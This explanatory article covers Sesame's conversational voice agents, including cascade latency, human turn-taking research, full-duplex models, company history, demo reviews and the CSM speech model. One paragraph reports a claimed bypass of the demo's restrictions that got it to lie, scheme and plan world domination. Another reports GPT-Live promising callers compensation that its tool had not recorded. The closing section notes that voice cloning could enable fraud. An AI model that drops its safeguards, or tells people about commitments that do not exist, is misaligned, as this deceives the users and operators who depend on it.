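# Sesame's iOS app and its conversational voice agents

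## How voice agents work and why timing is hard

On 27 May 2026, the startup Sesame released a preview iPhone app in which people talk with four AI characters, Maya, Miles, Simone and Charlie. They are voice agents, AI systems that hold spoken conversations and can use tools such as web search. In *Voice your curiosity*, the company's launch post, Jiang puts timing among the top requirements for such agents, saying they should reply quickly and at the right moments. These aims conflict because the surest way to know that someone has finished speaking is to wait.

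### The chain, stage by stage

Many voice agents are chains of separate programs, which engineers call cascades. *Building Enterprise Realtime Voice Agents from Scratch* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial from Salesforce's AI research group, builds one and includes the code and timings for each part.

In their system, the user's browser sends sound to a server in slices of 20 milliseconds (ms). A small voice activity detection (VAD) program detects whether someone is speaking, without identifying any words. Meanwhile, a speech recogniser produces provisional transcripts that change as more sound arrives, then a final one. Once the VAD has registered 700 ms of unbroken silence, the system treats the user as finished and sends the final transcript to a large language model, which writes the reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A buffer collects the tokens until they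 form a sentence, with rules so that the full stop in "Dr." does not count as the end of one. Speech synthesis turns that sentence into audio, which plays while the language model is still writing the next. If the reply needs a fact or an action from outside, the model first requests a tool and waits for the result.

Latency here is the delay between the end of the user's speech and the system's response. Qiu and colleagues estimate that the first sound takes about 1,600 ms when recognition, the language model and synthesis run strictly in sequence, and about 900 ms when the stages overlap. Neither estimate includes the 700 ms of silence. The following budget adds it to their measurements (the sentence-buffer figure comes from a separate run with a different setup).

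| Stage | Time taken | Added to the user's wait |
|---|---|---|
| Silence before the system treats the turn as over | 700 ms | 700 ms |
| Speech recognition, to the final transcript | 402 ms | 0 ms |
| Language model, to the first token | 457 ms | 457 ms |
| Completing the first sentence | 143 ms | 143 ms |
| Speech synthesis, to the first audio | 221 ms | 221 ms |
| Total | | 1,521 ms |

Speech recognition adds no delay because it runs during the silence in which the system is deciding whether the caller has finished. *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation* (Popoca Moran, de Avila-Armenta and colleagues, 2026) checked this on two other cascades, which negotiated freight rates with a recorded caller. In at least 99% of responses, the final transcript was ready before the system decided the caller's turn was over.

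Even 1.5 seconds is optimistic, because the audio also has to travel. Popoca Moran and colleagues measured delays from the caller's end and found that transport added 188 ms for a cascade on the same computer and 637 ms for one that went through a cloud server. That brings the total to about 1.7 or 2.2 seconds. For replies that used no tool, the median waits they measured were 1.8 and 2.1 seconds, which is closer to those totals than one would expect given that the components differ. A tool call added roughly another second.

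Published latencies are often much lower, but they depend on when the measurement starts. The Salesforce tutorial's headline figure of 755 ms is the sum of the last three stages in a single test, and excludes recognition and the wait for silence. *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026), on voice agents in health care, allows 750 to 1,000 ms: 150 to 300 for end-of-turn detection and recognition together, about 500 for the language model and 100 to 200 for synthesis. The last two figures are close to Salesforce's. Nearly all the difference is in the first, and a system that waits for 700 ms of silence cannot complete detection and recognition within 300 ms.

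### Turns, pauses and interruptions

The terms for what happens in those few hundred milliseconds come mostly from conversation analysis, the study of how people take turns speaking. *TurnBench* (Eskimez, Kumar and colleagues), Sesame's work on measuring conversational timing, uses them in much the same way.

- A turn is everything one speaker says while holding the floor: "I went to Lisbon in May and it rained all week."
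- The end of turn is the moment the speaker gives up the floor, as after "So where should I go next year?"
- A mid-turn pause is a silence after which the same speaker goes on: "I was thinking of... maybe Porto."
- A backchannel is a listener's sign of attention that does not claim the floor, such as "mm-hmm" while the other person is still describing the hotel.
- An interruption is speech by the listener that does take the floor mid-turn: "Wait, which hotel?"
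- Prosody is the rhythm, pitch, stress and pace of speech, which separates "You're leaving." from "You're leaving?"

Software that detects only whether someone is speaking cannot distinguish a mid-turn pause from the end of a turn when the silence begins, or a backchannel from an interruption when the user starts talking over the agent. By the time the difference is clear, the right moment to act has usually passed.

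### How people time their replies

People typically leave a gap of around 200 ms between turns in conversation. *Universals and cultural variation in turn-taking in conversation* (Stivers et al., 2009) compared conversations in ten languages, from those of small indigenous communities to major world languages, and found that speakers of all ten avoid talking over each other and keep the silence between turns short. Average gaps after yes-no questions ranged from 7 ms in Japanese to about 470 ms in Danish, with English at 236 ms.

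*Expanded transition spaces* reports slower responses in the Australian Aboriginal language Garrwa, which is outside that sample. The gap between question and answer averaged 750 ms across 62 pairs, though the paper's methods differ too much for a strict comparison. Eskimez and colleagues point out that a voice agent with timing calibrated on English might strike a Japanese speaker as sluggish and a Danish speaker as pushy.

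A 200 ms response is striking because speech takes much longer to prepare. *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language* (Levinson and Torreira, 2015) compiles laboratory evidence that naming a picture takes about 600 ms: 175 to settle on the concept, 75 to find the word, 80 to retrieve its sounds, 125 to arrange them into syllables and 145 to ready the mouth. A short sentence describing a simple scene takes about 1,500 ms. Someone who answers 200 ms after a question ends must therefore have started planning during the question and predicted when it would end.

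Critics object that over 40% of gaps are longer than 200 ms, about the fastest a person can respond to a signal, so listeners may often just be reacting to silence. Levinson and Torreira reply that silence takes time to recognise. Consonants such as "p" and "t" contain silent stretches of up to 180 ms, so a listener needs about 200 ms to be sure that speech has stopped. The listener then needs at least another 200 ms to produce even a vowel held ready, or 350 ms to choose between two possible replies. Recognising the silence and choosing a reply would therefore take about 550 ms, yet between 70 and 82% of turn changes happen within 500 ms.

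They also describe a quiz experiment that tested speech planning directly. The experimenters placed the decisive clue, "also called 007", either early or late in a question and recorded the contestants' brain activity. Signs of speech planning appeared within half a second of the clue, even when much of the question was still to come. *Ultrasound measurements of interactive turn-taking in question-answer sequences* reasonably cautions that naming pictures in a laboratory is not much like conversation, and that many real turns open with a filler or follow a backchannel. These differences may make the timing less puzzling, but they do not explain the quiz result.

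Listeners use both words and prosody to predict when a speaker's turn will end. In one Dutch experiment, people pressed a button when they expected a turn to end. Flattening the pitch had little effect on their accuracy, but masking the words greatly reduced it. In a later experiment, researchers took the word "student", spoken with final-sounding prosody, from the end of a short question and spliced it into the middle of a longer one. Listeners often pressed too early.

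People also read meaning into slow replies. Levinson and Torreira cite findings that gaps of 700 ms or more tend to precede unwelcome answers, and that listeners start to suspect such an answer at around 600 ms. A cascade that takes 1.5 seconds to reply is well past both thresholds on every turn, though users may not interpret a machine's delay the same way.

### Why a silence threshold fails

No single timeout suits every speaker, so shortening the 700 ms wait doesn't solve the problem. *The Trade-off Was in the Labels* (Li and Shi, 2026) gives three examples. A caller reading out a phone number pauses between groups of digits, somebody who says "Stop!" has finished in one word, and a long technical question has pauses between its clauses. Deployed systems use timeouts of 500 to 1,000 ms. When Li and Shi played recordings of ten-digit numbers, a 500 ms timeout interrupted twice per number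 on average. A 1,000 ms timeout still interrupted about three times for every four numbers, and it would make the person who said "Stop!" wait a full second.

Timing is hard in ordinary conversation too, because people pause mid-turn. *When Should a Voice Agent Speak?* (Bayrak, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) examined six Turkish video calls and found a median mid-turn pause of 500 ms. An agent with a fixed timeout would have to wait 1.38 seconds at the end of every turn to interrupt no more than one in ten of these pauses.

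Pauses within one person's speech are about 140 ms longer, on average, than gaps between speakers. The classic account of turn-taking, which Sacks, Schegloff and Jefferson published in 1974, explains why. If the current speaker has selected someone, that person talks next. Otherwise anyone else may start, and the current speaker may continue only if nobody does. A silence timer treats a long silence as the end of a turn, but longer silences tend to be the ones it should wait through.

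Using the speaker's words to detect the end of a turn helps, though how much is disputed. Li and Shi trained a small recogniser to mark the end of a turn when the words so far form a complete thought and at least 300 ms of silence has passed. On recorded English meetings, it responded after a median of 390 ms with few false alarms. But the same model, which had not been trained on dictation, interrupted each dictated phone number about five times because every group of digits looked complete. A later version, also trained on dictated numbers, interrupted only about once for every six numbers but raised more false alarms in the meetings. Bayrak and colleagues found a much smaller benefit from the same idea. Adding a language model's estimate of completeness to the timer saved about 90 ms at an equal rate of interruption.

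The two results probably differ partly because the studies score errors differently. Li and Shi do not count an error when the system answers during a pause of 0.3 to 2 seconds between two utterances by the same speaker, reasoning that nothing it had heard so far could have shown whether the speaker would continue. Bayrak and colleagues count this as an interruption, and the person speaking would presumably see it the same way.

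### Full-duplex models

A full-duplex model listens and speaks at the same time, so it needs no separate program to detect when the user has finished. *RetroThinker* (2026) describes how Moshi, an early open example, handles three streams in parallel, in steps of 80 ms: the user's audio, its own audio, and a running text of what it is saying. At each step, one network reads all three streams and predicts the next piece of text, and a second network produces the matching slice of sound. The model can also output silence. *WavChat* (2024), a survey of spoken dialogue models, gives Moshi's latency as 200 ms in practice, about the same as the gap between turns in human conversation.

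A model can take in and produce audio without being full-duplex. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), the earlier Advanced Voice Mode did both within one model but waited for silence before replying, so a short pause or background noise could trigger a reply. Its July 2026 successor, GPT‑Live, is full-duplex. It chooses many times per second whether to speak, keep listening or call a tool, and it passes web searches and harder reasoning to a text model while the conversation continues. *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* (Uberti and Malkani, 2026) describes another weakness of the cascade that this design avoids. A transcript leaves out tone and pacing, which human listeners rely on as cues.

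Popoca Moran and colleagues compared GPT‑Live with the two cascades in freight negotiations, all on default settings. When the recorded caller said "uh-huh" or a similar backchannel while the agent was talking, the cascades stopped 47 times out of 50 and often treated the sound as an answer. In five of 30 calls, a cascade registered a deal because of an "ok" of this kind, which GPT‑Live never did in its 15 calls. GPT‑Live fell silent at 20 of 29 backchannels, but also at 13 of 29 moments when the caller had not spoken, so some of the 20 stops were its own pauses. It misheard about 3% of spoken sums of money, compared with about 13% for the cascades.

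It is less clear whether speech models respond faster than cascades. GPT‑Live's median wait was 2.4 seconds and the faster cascade's was 2.6, a difference that was not statistically significant. Most of the gap between GPT‑Live's 2.4 seconds and the 0.8 that OpenAI advertises came from the audio's trip through the company's service. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger difference on spoken tasks that required tools, with a cascade taking 10.12 seconds and the fastest speech model 4.25. However, that model took its turn only 78% of the time, while the cascade always did.

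A developer has less control over the single model than over a cascade. Developers can swap or time each part of a cascade separately, and the reply exists as text before anyone hears it. GPT‑Live often began speaking before a tool had returned its result, and in 61 of 77 negotiations it offered the caller compensation that the tool had not recorded, compared with 16 and 20 for the cascades.

A cascade cannot speak during what it classifies as the user's turn, which is a limitation but sometimes useful. In *InteractionBench* (2026), GPT‑Live appeared to wait through 23 of 30 mid-turn pauses when timed at the user's end, but by its server's clock it had spoken in 28 of the 30. A connection delay of about 1.5 seconds had pushed much of that speech past the pause. With a faster connection, it would talk over the user more often.

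## Sesame's founding and the Maya and Miles demo, 2023 to 2025

Brendan Iribe, Ankit Kumar and Ryan Brown founded Sesame in June 2023, with Iribe as chief executive, Kumar as chief technology officer and Brown as founding engineer. The company worked out of public view until 27 February 2025, when it opened a web page where visitors could talk aloud with two AI characters, Maya and Miles. Within days, reviewers compared the experience to talking with a person.

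### The founders and the Oculus connection

Iribe had co-founded and run Oculus VR, the maker of the Rift virtual-reality headset, which Facebook (now Meta) bought for $2 billion in 2014. He left Facebook in 2018 because he disagreed with its virtual-reality strategy, according to heise online's *Oculus founders reunited*. Kumar built Ubiquity6, an augmented-reality startup, from 2017 to 2021. After the chat company Discord bought it, he led engineering on Discord's AI chatbot, Clyde, until 2023. Brown worked at Oculus from 2013 to 2019 and then directed research engineering at Meta's Reality Labs. Most of these dates come from *Sesame AI*, a company profile from Contrary Research (Yuan and Neo, 2025).

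Iribe and Kumar met through Iribe's personal investment in Ubiquity6. Kumar's co-founder there was Anjney Midha, who later became an investor at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). Midha (2025), in *Investing in Sesame AI*, recalls months of working sessions at a dining table before Sesame existed. His firm later led Sesame's first large funding round, so he praises the founders as both a former business partner and an investor.

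Iribe is the only founder of Sesame who also co-founded Oculus, although press accounts often describe Sesame as founded by "Oculus co-founders". Road to VR's *Former Oculus Execs Are Jumping Back into Wearables with Sesame Smart Glasses* lists Oculus's 2012 founders as Palmer Luckey, Iribe, Michael Antonov and Nate Mitchell. McAloon (2019), in *Oculus co-founder Nate Mitchell departs Facebook*, adds Andrew Scott Reisse. Brown is on neither list and joined Oculus a year after it began.

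The plural probably comes from Mitchell, who joined Sesame as chief product officer in June 2025, two years after its founding. He had left Facebook in 2019 and started a game studio, Mountaintop. The studio announced its closure within six months of releasing its shooter *Spectre Divide*. A NeuronFeed profile lists him as a co-founder of Sesame and omits Brown. *Sesame*, a page by the investor Redpoint, names Iribe, Kumar and Brown.

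Sesame was still small when Mitchell arrived. Yuan and Neo put its staff at 61 in July 2025. By then Johan Schalkwyk, its machine-learning lead and the first author of its technical work on speech, had left to lead work on voice at Meta.

### Three rounds of funding

By October 2025, Sesame had raised about $308 million in three rounds.

| Round | Date | Amount | Lead investors |
|---|---|---|---|
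| Seed | September 2023 | $10.1 million | Unknown |
| Series A | Probably November 2023 | $47.5 million | a16z |
| Series B | Announced 21 October 2025 | $250 million | Sequoia Capital and Spark Capital |

Sources disagree on the date of the Series A. Yuan and Neo write that Sesame closed it on 27 February 2025, "within weeks" of unveiling the demo. That can't be right, because the demo opened on the same day. Midha's post, also from that day, states that a16z had led the round but gives no amount or closing date. Road to VR, citing the business database Crunchbase, dates the round to November 2023. Most likely, the round closed in 2023 and Yuan and Neo mistook the date of Midha's post for the closing date.

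If the Series A closed in 2023, a16z invested before Sesame had shown the public anything, so the demo's popularity cannot have attracted that money.

The seed round is the least certain of the three rounds. The only source for its date is a NeuronFeed profile that is wrong about the founders. The amount, about $10.1 million, is more certain. It comes from subtracting the Series A from Crunchbase's total before the Series B, $57,624,975.

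The demo clearly helped with the Series B. In *Partnering with Sesame*, a post from October 2025, Sequoia partners Cahn and Botha write that colleagues spent hours talking to Maya and Miles and that this led the firm to invest. In April 2025, Sesame was reportedly seeking more than $200 million at a $1 billion valuation. SiliconANGLE's *Sesame raises $250M to advance lifelike voice companions and wearable devices* (2025) dates the funding announcement to 21 October, and Road to VR's *Former Oculus Execs’ AI Smart Glasses Startup ‘Sesame’ Raises $250M Series B* names Spark and Sequoia as the lead investors. The money was for voice technology and the smart glasses that Sesame plans to sell with it.

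### What the demo was for

The research preview was a web page where visitors could call Maya, who has a female voice, or Miles, who has a male one. The conversations were in English and could be about anything. People asked for stories, games and advice, and could interrupt the agent.

Sesame called the two characters "companions" at the time, though Sesame now describes its products as "personal agents". The thinking behind them appears in the launch post, Iribe and Kumar's *Crossing the uncanny valley of conversational voice* (2025). They argue that an assistant with a flat, neutral voice struggles to keep a place in daily life once the novelty has worn off, and that its flatness eventually becomes exhausting. Their remedy is "voice presence", which they define as "the magical quality that makes spoken interactions feel real, understood, and valued". It has four components:

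- Emotional intelligence means recognising the speaker's mood and responding to it.
- Conversational dynamics covers timing, pauses, interruptions and emphasis.
- Contextual awareness means matching tone and style to the situation.
- Consistent personality means remaining the same character throughout, and an appropriate one.

This is a design goal with no score to measure it. Iribe and Kumar tested their speech model on things such as pronunciation and how natural its recordings sound, but those tests cannot show whether a person talking with Maya feels understood.

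Under the heading "We're not there yet", they wrote that they were still working on personality, memory, expressivity and appropriateness. They acknowledged that the speech model behind the demo did not capture the structure of a conversation, including who speaks when, although timing is part of their definition of voice presence. They had also tuned the two companions that early users met for friendliness and expressivity, to show what the approach could do.

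The "uncanny valley" in the post's title is the unease people feel at something almost human. Midha thought the technology was close to getting past it, but Iribe, according to TechSpot, described the technology as "firmly in the valley".

### Admiration and unease

Sean Hollister of The Verge tells Amazon's Alexa to shut up almost every day, but wanted to keep talking to Maya. The University of Maryland's *Oculus co-founder Brendan Iribe's next act* (2025) reprints part of his review. Hollister asked for a Dungeons & Dragons-style fantasy adventure, then interrupted to ask Maya to join the story. Maya immediately added a gnome engineer, also called Maya, who was building deathtraps to protect Hollister's castle from orcs. Hollister still noticed some "chatbot nonsense", but the exchange, with its natural-sounding pauses, felt more like real conversation than anything he had tried before.

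Eric Hal Schwartz tested interruptions more deliberately in TechRadar's *I tried the most realistic AI voice companion ever created*. Schwartz interrupted Maya's story about a detective who is also a magician to ask about the detective's favourite trick. Maya described one called The Vanishing Witness and, when Schwartz asked for the story again, returned to the interrupted scene. This impressed Schwartz more than anything else in the session, though it mainly shows that Maya could keep track of a conversation, which is different from sounding human.

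The delivery made Schwartz forget that Maya was a machine. Maya would chuckle, hesitate, or abandon a sentence and start again. It sometimes interrupted Schwartz and then apologised. But some of the hesitations felt "a little measured", and faults in the audio revealed that the voice was artificial. Schwartz called the results impressive and a little unsettling.

In Beebom's *I Tried Sesame AI’s Voice Companion*, the reviewer suddenly laughed to see how Maya would react, and Maya asked, "Why are you giggling?" This suggests the system detected more than the user's words. The reviewer also thought the conversation felt full-duplex, though Iribe and Kumar describe full-duplex models as something they hoped to build later.

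Other users noticed practical faults. Trang, a user on the product-review site Product Hunt, loved the pauses and jokes but found that background noise disrupted the voices. Buntz (2025), in *The R&D story behind Sesame AI*, ranked the voices among the most human-sounding yet, but noticed occasional delays and found that the system sometimes misread emotion, though it detected sarcasm better than older voice systems. Yuan and Neo give Sesame's response time as 200 to 300 ms, which would match the gap between human speakers, but they don't say who measured it or when the timing started.

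The best-known uneasy account came from PCWorld's Mark Hachman, whom TechSpot quotes at length. Maya reminded him of a former girlfriend. It hesitated as she did, lowered its voice when confiding something, and asked questions that seemed meant to establish intimacy. He was "so freaked out" that he ended the conversation.

Hachman was reacting to much the same behaviour that the admirers praised. Schwartz liked that Maya, when told about nerves over a work opportunity, paused and asked what was causing them. Trang felt the voices were really listening because they asked follow-up questions "to get me talking more". The reviewers largely agreed that the imitation was good but differed over whether they wanted it. Mike Elgan, quoted in ISPR's *MASA presence* (2025), called the demo the closest thing yet to the AI in *Her*, the 2013 film about a man who falls in love with his operating system.

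TechSpot also reports that some users described forming emotional connections with the voices. These accounts show that a brief call could produce strong feelings, but they come from people who chose to write about a new product, mostly in its first weeks. Finding out how common such feelings were, or how long they lasted, would take the kind of study that researchers have since run on other voice chatbots.

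On 4 March 2025, Freeman Jiang posted a recording on X and wrote that his group had bypassed the demo's restrictions and got it to lie, scheme and plan world domination in a friendly voice. TechSpot doubted the claims and left readers to judge the recording for themselves.

### More than a million people, about five minutes each

The usual measure of the demo's success, that more than a million people tried it, comes from Cahn and Botha's October 2025 post. They wrote that the demo reached this audience "in the first few weeks" and that the conversations totaled more than five million minutes. Sequoia had just co-led the Series B and had an interest in presenting the demo as a hit. Cahn and Botha do not give a source for the numbers, which presumably came from Sesame.

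Five million minutes across one million people averages about five minutes per person over those weeks, possibly spread over several calls. The average is rough because both figures are minimums. If Cahn and Botha rounded each down to the nearest million, the true average could be anywhere from 2.5 to 6 minutes.

An average also doesn't show how long a typical user talked. The total would be five million minutes if almost everyone stayed for about five minutes, or if 900,000 people left after one minute and the other 100,000 talked for 41 minutes each. In the second case, nine in ten visitors would hardly have used the demo. The Sequoia staff who talked for hours were far above the average, and they were also deciding whether to invest.

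The figures show that the demo quickly attracted a large audience. Demand may have been higher still, since TechSpot's writer could not get through and saw only a message that Sesame was working to add capacity. The average of about five minutes means at least some users stayed long enough for a real exchange.

Cahn and Botha do not report how many of the people who called in the first week were still calling a month or six months later, which is what one would need to know to measure continued use. They also do not explain how Sesame told returning visitors from new ones. The launch post's central argument, made by Iribe and Kumar, was that an expressive voice would hold people's interest after the novelty of an assistant wore off. That remains untested because the only usage figures cover the weeks when Maya and Miles were newest.

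### The closed iPhone beta

Cahn and Botha ended their post by inviting readers to apply to test Sesame's forthcoming iPhone app in a closed beta, a trial limited to approved testers. On the sign-up page, *Join the Beta Waitlist*, Sesame promised that the app would give Maya and Miles "new tools and capabilities" but did not list them. Applicants needed an iPhone running iOS 18 or later. Sesame distributed the app through TestFlight, Apple's service for sharing unreleased software, and told Android users that it was working on something for them too.

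Applicants also had to accept a testing agreement. According to Sesame's summary, they had to keep details of the programme confidential and could not share or transfer their accounts, but they could withdraw or cancel at any time. Unlike reviewers of the web demo, beta testers who kept to the agreement could not publish what Maya said to them or how it made them feel, so the public had little independent evidence of how the app worked before its release in May 2026.

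## The speech model Sesame published in 2025

Maya and Miles spoke through the Conversational Speech Model (CSM), which Sesame described on the day the demo opened and released in part two weeks later. Its designers wanted to solve what they call the one-to-many problem. The same sentence can be spoken naturally in many ways, and only the conversation shows which one fits. For example, a friend who has waited all week for the news would say "You got the job" very differently from a rival who wanted the post.

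An ordinary speech synthesiser receives only the sentence it is to speak. Iribe, Kumar and their colleagues argue that such a system can sound highly human and still lack the information to pick the right delivery. CSM also receives the conversation so far, as both text and audio, before it speaks a line.

### Turning sound into tokens

CSM consists of transformers, the networks behind large language models, which predict the next token in a sequence. A second of speech contains only a few words, but a recording of it contains tens of thousands of measurements, called samples. In *Neural audio codecs*, Volhejn (2025) trained a small transformer to predict samples one at a time. It could use only the previous 2,048 samples, or 128 ms of audio, and it took 30 minutes to produce ten seconds of babble without a recognisable word.

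The usual solution is a neural audio codec, in which one neural network compresses sound and another restores it. The compressing network turns each short slice of sound, or frame, into a list of numbers. The codec then finds the closest match in a codebook, a numbered list of entries learned in training, and keeps only that entry's number. A transformer can predict this number, called an audio token, much as it predicts a word.

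A single codebook precise enough for natural speech would need an enormous number of entries. Residual vector quantization (RVQ) achieves the same precision with several small codebooks. The first gives a rough match, and each later one approximates the error that remains. In the example below, the numbers for one frame are (7.3, 2.8), and each codebook has four entries.

| Codebook | Its four entries | Closest entry | Total so far | Error left |
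|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 2), (2, 8), (8, 2), (8, 8) | Third | (8, 2) | (−0.7, 0.8) |
| 2 | (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) | Third | (7, 3) | (0.3, −0.2) |
| 3 | (0.25, 0.25), (0.25, −0.25), (−0.25, 0.25), (−0.25, −0.25) | Second | (7.25, 2.75) | (0.05, 0.05) |

The codec stores this frame as the tokens 3, 3, 2. To restore it, the codec adds the three entries and gets (7.25, 2.75), which is close to the original. The three codebooks hold only 12 entries in total but can represent 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 different frames.

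CSM uses Mimi, a codec from the research lab Kyutai that works at 12.5 frames a second, or 80 ms per frame. The released version of CSM has 32 codebooks with 2,051 possible values each, according to *Csm*, the model's documentation on the AI model-sharing platform Hugging Face. One second of speech therefore takes 400 tokens, compared with 24,000 samples of raw audio.

Knottenbelt explains in *How to Finetune Sesame AI's Speech Model on New Languages and Voices* that Mimi's first codebook learned to match the output of WavLM, an earlier speech model, so its tokens mostly encode what the person is saying. The chain of residuals runs through the other 31 codebooks, which encode the sound of the voice. Volhejn demonstrated this split by keeping a recording's first-codebook tokens and having a model regenerate the others, which produced the same words in a completely different voice.

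### From conversation to speech

Suppose a user announces good news, and a language model writes the reply "You got the job!" CSM turns that reply into sound as follows.

1. CSM puts the conversation in order: the text of each earlier turn, the audio of that turn, and finally the text of the new reply. A speaker number at the start of each text shows who is talking.
2. A large transformer, the backbone, reads the whole sequence and predicts the first-codebook token of the next frame.
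3. A much smaller transformer, the decoder, takes that token and the backbone's internal representation of the conversation, and predicts the other 31 tokens one after another.
4. Mimi turns the 32 tokens into 80 ms of sound.
5. The finished frame joins the sequence and the backbone starts on the next one, until it predicts an end marker.

Many earlier systems also began with the tokens that carry meaning, but they passed only those tokens to a second model, which filled in the sound. Any rhythm or pitch the tokens didn't capture was lost. CSM's decoder also receives the backbone's representation, which can carry information about delivery that the tokens lack.

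The design also shortens the wait for the first sound. An alternative method, the delay pattern, uses one large transformer for all the codebooks and staggers their tokens. Its first step predicts the first token of frame 1, its second step predicts the second token of frame 1 and the first token of frame 2, and so on. With N codebooks, frame 1 takes N steps to complete.

With 32 codebooks, the delay pattern needs 32 passes through the large backbone transformer before any audio can play. CSM needs one backbone pass and 31 passes through the small decoder. If a backbone pass took 10 ms and a decoder pass took 1 ms, the first frame would be ready after 320 ms with the delay pattern and 41 ms with CSM. If a backbone pass took 80 ms, just fast enough to keep up with live speech, the delay pattern would take 2.56 seconds to produce its first sound.

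After the first frame, the delay pattern is faster. On the same invented timings, it finishes another frame every 10 ms, while CSM takes 41 ms for each. This hardly matters in conversation, because either method keeps up as long as it finishes each frame within 80 ms. A 320 ms delay at the start matters more, because it is longer than the gap people usually leave between turns.

CSM also saves space by fitting all 32 tokens of a frame into one position of the backbone's sequence, which has 2,048 positions. If each token took its own position, the sequence would hold 64 frames, or about five seconds of audio. CSM can hold about two minutes of audio, or 1,500 frames, with 548 positions left for the text. Callers to the demo stayed for about five minutes on average, so unless Sesame gave the demo a longer window, the speech model would have lost the tone of the opening minutes by the end of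 such a call.

CSM controls how a line is spoken but cannot write the line. *CSM 1B* (2025), Sesame's description of the released model, advises developers to add a separate language model. In a cascade, CSM would therefore replace only the last stage, speech synthesis. When Maya asked the Beebom reviewer "Why are you giggling?", CSM cannot have written the question, so some other part of the demo must have detected the laugh. The launch post does not describe that part.

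### Training on a million hours of audio

Sesame trained CSM on about one million hours of publicly available audio, mostly in English. The team transcribed the recordings, labelled the speakers and cut the audio into segments. According to the European Open Source AI Index's *Conversational Speech Model*, Sesame provides no links to the recordings, so outsiders cannot check whose voices the model learned from.

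Sesame trained models of three sizes, measured in parameters, the values that a network adjusts as it learns. Each model went through the data five times.

| Model | Backbone parameters | Decoder parameters | Released in March 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 1 billion | 100 million | Yes |
| Small | 3 billion | 250 million | No |
| Medium | 8 billion | 300 million | No |

Despite its small size, the decoder used a lot of memory during training. A sequence of 2,048 audio frames requires 2,048 predictions from the backbone but 2,048 × 31 = 63,488 from the decoder. Sesame therefore trained the decoder on a random sixteenth of the frames, which in this example means 128 frames and 3,968 predictions. The backbone was still trained on every frame.

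Iribe and Kumar report no perceivable difference in the decoder's training error. The shortcut probably works because there is so much data. A million hours contain 45 billion frames, so a sixteenth still leaves 2.8 billion for each pass, and filling in the detail is a similar task from one frame to another. Training error is only indirect evidence of how speech sounds, though, and Sesame did not publish a listening test comparing models trained with and without the shortcut.

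### Sesame's own tests

Standard tests no longer separated good speech models, because CSM and other recent models were already close to human level on word error rate and similarity to a given voice. Word error rate is the share of words that a speech recogniser gets wrong when it transcribes the generated speech. To tell models apart, Sesame designed two harder pronunciation tests with 200 generated clips each. Software converted the clips into phonetic symbols and checked them.

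The first test used five words with two pronunciations each: "lead", "bass", "tear", "wound" and "row". A model had to use the text to pronounce "lead" correctly as the metal or the verb. The second test used ten words that people pronounce in different ways, such as "route", "data" and "caramel". If a speaker had already said "route" to rhyme with "shout", the model should pronounce it the same way in a later turn.

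Larger versions of CSM generally did better. The tests were too small to distinguish between similar scores, since a score of 80% on 200 clips has a margin of error of five or six percentage points, and 200 clips of the same five words provide less information than clips of 200 different words. The second test is more relevant to CSM's purpose, because a model that sees only text could match the earlier pronunciation only by luck. But repeating someone's pronunciation of "route" is much simpler than hearing that they are disappointed and answering accordingly.

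To test delivery, Sesame paid 80 people to compare clips from its largest model with human recordings from Expresso, a collection of expressive speech. Each rated about 15 examples on average, on a seven-point preference scale. In one study, listeners heard the two clips without context and chose the one that felt more like human speech. In the other, they also received the previous 90 seconds of the conversation, as audio and text, and chose the more appropriate continuation.

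Listeners had no clear preference between CSM and the humans without context, but consistently favoured the humans when given context. Iribe and Kumar conclude that a noticeable gap remains in conversational prosody. This pattern is to be expected from the one-to-many problem, because a delivery can sound perfectly human and still be wrong for the moment, and a listener who doesn't know what came before can't tell.

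Sesame changed the question as well as the context. The first judgements were about sounding human, and the second were about fitting the conversation. Listeners might have favoured the human recordings less if Sesame had asked about humanness both times, so the studies cannot show how much of the difference came from the context alone.

The finding of no preference also doesn't rule out a slight preference for the humans. Eighty people with 15 examples each make about 1,200 judgements, or 600 per study if Sesame divided them evenly. A 50–50 result would then have a margin of error of about four points, and probably more, because each person gave several judgements.

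Even a true tie would not mean that people mistake CSM for a person. *The State Of TTS* (Varadhan, Thomas and colleagues, 2025) measured how often listeners take machine speech for human. Systems said to have reached human parity on the basis of comparisons like Sesame's often failed this test. Varadhan and colleagues also warn that monotonous human recordings set a low bar, a problem Sesame reduced by choosing expressive ones.

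A more direct test of the design would compare CSM's speech when it is given the earlier audio with its speech when it is given only the transcript. The launch post reports no such comparison. It would be useful because a model can receive audio and make little use of it. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (Ayllon, Baird et al., 2026) compared voice agents with and without access to the user's tone and found that some relied mainly on the words.

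People in both studies judged finished clips, so the results do not cover reply speed or interruptions, which also shaped reviews of the demo.

### The release of March 2025

On 13 March 2025, Sesame released the smallest model, CSM-1B. The Decoder (2025) reported that the model's Apache 2.0 licence allows commercial use with few restrictions. Developers received the trained model and the code to generate speech with it, but not the two larger models, the training code or the recordings. CSM-1B is a base model that can produce many voices but has no fixed voice of its own, so developers did not get Maya or Miles either.

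Outside developers soon filled some of the gaps. Knottenbelt wrote the missing training code and published a guide to adapting the model to new voices and languages. CSM became part of Hugging Face's Transformers software library on 20 May (Sesame, 2025), and that version also supports training. Miso Labs has since copied the design at the largest size, which Sesame had held back. Its *Miso TTS 8B* describes a "Sesame-style CSM" with a backbone of 8 billion parameters and a decoder of 300 million.

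It is unclear which size ran the demo. According to The Decoder, Maya used a fine-tuned version of CSM-1B, meaning one with extra training for a particular purpose. Sesame describes the model only as a fine-tuned variant of CSM, without giving its size. Knottenbelt thinks the demos probably did not use CSM-1B. The downloadable CSM-1B has a different voice from Maya's and is quite possibly much smaller than the model in the demo.

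### Voice cloning

CSM can copy a voice because it continues a conversation in the same voices. This helps an agent sound like the same character from one line to the next. But a user can also supply a recording of a real person, with a transcript, as the conversation so far, then have CSM say new words in that person's voice. The Decoder warned that one minute of audio was enough and that this could enable fraud. A minute of audio takes up only 750 of the model's 2,048 positions.

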